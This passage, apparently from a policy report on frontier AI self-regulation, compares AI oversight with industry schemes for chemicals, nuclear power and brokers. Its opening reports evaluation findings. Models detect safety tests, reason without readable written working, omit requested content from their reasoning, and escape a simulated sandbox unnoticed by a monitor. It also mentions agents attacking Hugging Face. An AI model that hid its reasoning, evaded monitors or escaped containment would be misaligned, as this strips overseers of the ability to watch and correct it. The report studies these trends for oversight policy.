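The other measures rely heavily on tests, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases when AISI examined it. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often detect tests too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently, so the 96 percent figure does not measure deception.

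One response to AI agents recognising tests is to rely more on monitoring their actions and written reasoning. AISI measured several properties that make this monitoring possible. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning work best if the model has to write down its thinking to do anything difficult. AISI tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing any working, and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the results. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model AISI had tested. Solving mathematics problems is different from secretly planning harm, but the result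 means that a model can now do much more thinking that a monitor cannot read.

AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to do it consistently over tens of thousands of words. The experiment does not show how often models would omit content without being told to.

In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32 percent.

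The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Including those runs, it escaped undetected about 16 percent of the time. AISI had also tested a version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a released model would escape. They are better evidence of the trend in what monitors miss. AISI saw no sign that this trend would reverse by itself, but it still considers monitoring useful.

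Records of ordinary work are more valuable to inspectors than staged tests, because a model has less reason to suspect an evaluation while it is fixing a real bug for an engineer. Evaluators can go through the logs afterwards. At OpenAI, METR plans to examine such records from training, and Apollo Research plans to examine records from internal use. Outsiders who test only a finished model cannot do this, which is a strong argument for giving embedded evaluators broad access.

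Weaker monitoring also affects Pachocki's proposal, which would make companies wait at each limit until they could monitor their models well enough. AISI's evidence suggests that monitoring is getting harder as models improve, so companies that followed the rule honestly might have to wait a long time. A company could shorten the wait by choosing an easy milestone, unless someone else set the milestone and checked whether it had been reached.

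## Self-regulation in other industries

Chemical companies, nuclear utilities and stockbrokers have tried to hold one another to common standards, and researchers have had decades to measure the results. Some of these schemes changed how companies behaved, but at least one seems to have improved its members' image more than it helped the people living near their factories.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

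In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share who viewed it favourably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which covered more than 100 management practices.

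The codes specified what companies had to work on but not how much they had to achieve. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to check it, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no company for falling short. Frontier developers have similar discretion under their safety frameworks.

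In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the emissions reports that US factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

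Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain because it loses statistical significance when King and Lenox look only at how companies changed after joining or leaving. Few companies did either, though, so this test could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox found no sign in either test that the programme reduced pollution.

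The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members made faster cuts after 1990, while members continued at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more carefully at first, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

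Companies that join such a programme may also differ from the rest in ways that affect pollution. To deal with this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow may decide to join. Its plant in Louisiana then belongs to a member too, although nothing else about it has changed.

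The final version of their study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that members' plants produced 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent non-member plants. The average plant was cutting pollution by 4 percent a year, so membership cancelled almost four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain, because an earlier draft with fewer plants found increases of only 7 to 9 percent, and only in some of its tests.

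The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. By their main method, membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. By a second method, it prevented only 0.66. Self-interest would explain the contrast with pollution, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and stops production, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If AI companies behave similarly, self-regulation should work better against the theft of model weights than against the hazard externality.

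### What outside certification added

The chemical industry at first resisted King and Lenox's findings, but later changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and set up a system for disciplining members. King, who describes these changes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, thought they were helping. Members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

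Later studies are less encouraging. The programme made outside certification mandatory for members in 2005, so researchers could compare members and non-members before and after that year. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. Some plants may still have improved.

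One possible reason is that the certifiers checked the wrong thing. If a code requires a waste reduction programme but sets no limit on waste, a certifier can approve a programme that achieves very little. The audits in the White House Joint Commitment have a similar weakness.

Members still benefited from joining. According to King, Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the industry. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members also received fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency. Planned inspections are the best measure of whether the agency favoured members, because it does not schedule them in response to a facility's recent conduct. The agency may have been right to inspect members less if they had fewer accidents, but the same leniency towards pollution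 would have been a mistake.

A voluntary scheme can also take the place of a law. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied self-regulation after the 2010 spill, gives coal ash as an example. US electric utilities opposed rules on this toxic waste and followed a voluntary action plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

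### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

The most admired scheme is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the nuclear industry founded in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes it as a surprising success. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (Rees, quoted in Taylor and Wolak, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, 2012). Power companies could make electricity in other ways, so one more bad accident could have closed every nuclear plant in the country.

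INPO inspects each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, about a third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and a third are employees of other plants who join for that inspection only. They spend two weeks on site and another three or four weeks preparing and writing up their findings. METR's first long assessment at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, compared with about 40 for the on-site part of an INPO inspection.

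INPO gives each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out every plant's grade. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but as of the commission's 2011 report, INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. INPO also congratulates the plants that got a 1 in front of all the guests at a dinner, so guests from the other plants can tell that theirs did not.

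The industry's mutual insurer also charges plants with top INPO grades less. It may look at the grades in INPO's office but cannot take copies. It requires companies to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. A company that left INPO could lose its insurance, and by 2011 none had tried to leave.

INPO's peer pressure is backed by the power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants and can close them. INPO normally doesn't share its grades with the NRC, but it does report serious problems at a plant. At Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, peer pressure failed for years until the NRC acted. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the plant, where some employees slept on the job. The company's response did not satisfy the inspectors, and their concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. INPO then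 convened a panel that condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

The public cannot see INPO's grades for nuclear plants. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* defends this secrecy, arguing that operators will not criticise one another frankly in public and that INPO still shares the operating lessons. The secrecy is reasonable if a regulator can step in when private criticism fails, but without a regulator it would mainly protect the plants with bad grades.

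### How much INPO improved safety

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. Their average output rose from less than 50 percent of capacity in the early 1970s to almost 91 percent in 2010, and emergency shutdowns became rarer. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) explains that these shutdowns raise the risk of a serious accident because they place extreme stress on equipment.

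It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat Three Mile Island as the start of a sudden, permanent increase in the intensity of government safety regulation, and INPO began work the same year. There were also no non-members to compare INPO's members with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join such a scheme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Researchers could discover Responsible Care's failure because most chemical companies were outside it, but a similar failure at INPO would have been much harder to detect.

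INPO also missed safety problems. In March 2002, when INPO had existed for 22 years, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. GAO, the audit office of Congress, called the corrosion the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC itself had all failed to review relevant operating experience adequately. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and asked whether an organisation funded by the industry can be impartial.

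INPO's early success may have depended on a lack of competition, since most utilities sold power at regulated prices. About half of the country's commercial reactors later passed to independent companies that had to compete. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety improved after the sales. In an article for LSE (2014), Hausman suggests that a competing company loses profits during a long shutdown, whereas a regulated utility could often pass its costs on to customers. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* disputes the size of the improvement. After correcting what it describes as errors in the data and methods, it reports much smaller effects, none of which was robust when 2008 and 2009 were excluded.

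Even on the less favourable reading, competition did not make the reactors measurably less safe. But INPO and the NRC continued to inspect them. Reactor owners also lose money whenever an unsafe reactor has to stop, whereas an AI developer keeps earning money from a model that could help someone build a weapon until someone uses it to build one.

### Inspectors who need customers

Competition between inspectors is a separate problem. New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested, and private garages do the tests. The driver pays for the test and wants the car to pass, but if the garage is too lenient, other people breathe the exhaust.

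*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Although the law was the same for every garage, those with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which helps explain the leniency.

If a frontier developer can replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one, evaluators have a reason to be lenient, even if none of them consciously lowers its standards. Even unpaid evaluators such as METR and Transluce depend on the companies for access. Power companies cannot switch to a more lenient inspector because INPO is the only one of its kind. The proposed AI standards body would have the same advantage if it employed the evaluators itself.

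### Discipline and capture among stockbrokers

FINRA, the model for that proposed body, has more formal power over its members than INPO does. In a typical year it bars hundreds of people from the business. Customers and employers can look up a broker's record in its public register.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used this register to follow advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of the dismissed advisers found new jobs in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Many firms therefore punished misconduct, but others undid part of the punishment by hiring the dismissed advisers.

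FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was the clearest example of capture, in which an overseer serves the companies it oversees. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994) studied 100 heavily traded stocks and found that for 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 3/8. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at the same quotes lost at least $250 to the dealers instead of $125.

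The association was supposed to police those dealers, but in 1996 its government supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission, concluded that it had failed and that the dealers had too much influence over it. The association had to spend an extra $100 million on better oversight. As with Responsible Care, academics exposed the problem using data that the scheme's members did not control, and in this case a regulator could then force a change.

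The Securities and Exchange Commission has also trusted companies too much. In 2004 it started a voluntary programme that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. The commission's chairman ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### The conditions for success and frontier AI

The better schemes had several things in common, some of which overlap with the conditions for cooperation that Askell and colleagues proposed in theory.

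| Condition | Responsible Care before certification | INPO | Broker self-regulation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Credible expulsion | Possible on paper | Yes, through insurance | Yes, by law | No |
| Regulator behind the scheme | None that enforced the codes | Can close a plant | Supervises the scheme and approves its rules | Fines in the EU; mostly informal pressure in the US |
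| Comparable measurements | Public emissions data, which the scheme did not use | One grading scale | Public prices and records | Few |
| Little direct rivalry | No | Yes, at first | No | No |

Companies that share a reputation have a reason to start a self-regulation scheme. Nash observes that US trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or consider unsafe. The White House agreement fits this pattern, since it came about two months after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But AI companies suffer less from one another's incidents than nuclear utilities do. Anthropic held a record share offering four months after the attack, although it had disclosed several incidents of its own.

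Taylor and Wolak explain why banks do less than nuclear companies to restrain one another. People think the economy cannot manage without finance, so a crisis does not threaten to close the whole industry. The US government increasingly treats AI as indispensable too, because of its rivalry with China. If the government would never let an accident shut down the AI industry, each developer has less reason to worry about a careless rival.

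A shared reputation can also lead companies to improve their image instead of their conduct. King and Lenox note that a fishing community suffers directly when its members overfish, whereas chemical companies suffered from pollution mainly when it harmed their image. Chemical companies could therefore protect themselves by changing public opinion instead of reducing emissions. An AI association could likewise protect its members by publishing reassuring reports, which is a good reason to separate the people who inspect companies from those who lobby for them. The Deepwater Horizon commission rejected the oil industry's trade association as a safety inspector because it also lobbied for the industry.

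The threat of expulsion is the weakest part of self-regulation in AI. A developer that left the Frontier Model Forum would lose some warnings about jailbreaks but could still release its next model on schedule. Insurance could give an AI industry body more power, as one expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues suggested, but only if developers needed to be insured. The largest could probably do without insurance unless a law or their major customers required it.

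Threats of punishment are more credible when regulators back them. Neither the European Commission nor the US government has yet shown that it will act on an AI inspector's warning as the NRC did at Peach Bottom. Officials may also relax their oversight once companies regulate themselves, as they did with coal ash. The White House's preference for self-regulation makes this a real risk.

AI companies could most easily improve their measurements. King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care because every large factory had to report its emissions in the same way. They add that such an investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier developers' test results are seldom comparable. If every developer had to report a few figures in the same form, such as how many serious incidents its monitors caught and missed, outsiders could compare companies without learning how anyone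 trains a model.

Rivalry between AI companies is much harder to change. INPO can borrow engineers from one utility to inspect another because utilities sell power in different places and use similar reactors. Anthropic would not let Google engineers spend two weeks studying its training methods, and antitrust lawyers might object if it did. The oil industry had the same worry when the Deepwater Horizon commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. An AI body could hire permanent staff instead, though it would have to match the industry's salaries, as INPO does. INPO spent $99 million in 2010, less than $1 million per reactor. The same total budget for an AI body would be small compared with the cost of training frontier models.

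Self-regulation has disciplined some brokers even though they compete fiercely. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, is therefore a more realistic model for AI than INPO, its counterpart in nuclear power, provided that the AI body has similar legal backing. This is true despite FINRA's history of capture by the industry.

### Faster change and foreign rivals

None of these industries changed as quickly as AI. INPO visits each plant every two years, and when Taylor and Wolak wrote in 2012, American utilities had not completed a new reactor since 1996. If Anthropic kept releasing models as quickly as it followed Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, it would release ten more between visits. An AI inspector would have to follow development continuously, as embedded evaluators are meant to do.

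The schemes also improved slowly. INPO took more than eight years to establish its authority at Peach Bottom, and Responsible Care took about 15 years to require outside certification. Rapid change can be dangerous even if an industry becomes safer in the long run. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a study by Bier examined deregulation in US aviation, US railways and British nuclear power. She found no evidence that deregulation caused widespread safety lapses, but warned that the speed of change afterwards could create hazards and that companies should watch staffing and restructuring especially closely. AI companies often restructure and change their staffing.

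Foreign competition is the other large difference. A utility in Pennsylvania that spent more on safety did not lose its customers to a reactor in China, so INPO could work without foreign members. An American AI developer that slows down can lose customers to a Chinese one. A safety body with only American members could make American companies more careful but still leave people exposed to models built in other countries.

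After the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators extended peer inspection across borders by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. Its members include Chinese and Russian companies. These companies give up few sales by helping an American plant avoid an accident, and they have good reason to help, since the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan led several European countries to abandon nuclear power. AI developers have more to lose by opening their laboratories to foreign rivals, but they could begin by sharing techniques that make a model safer without making it more capable, such as ways to detect when agents have left their test environment.
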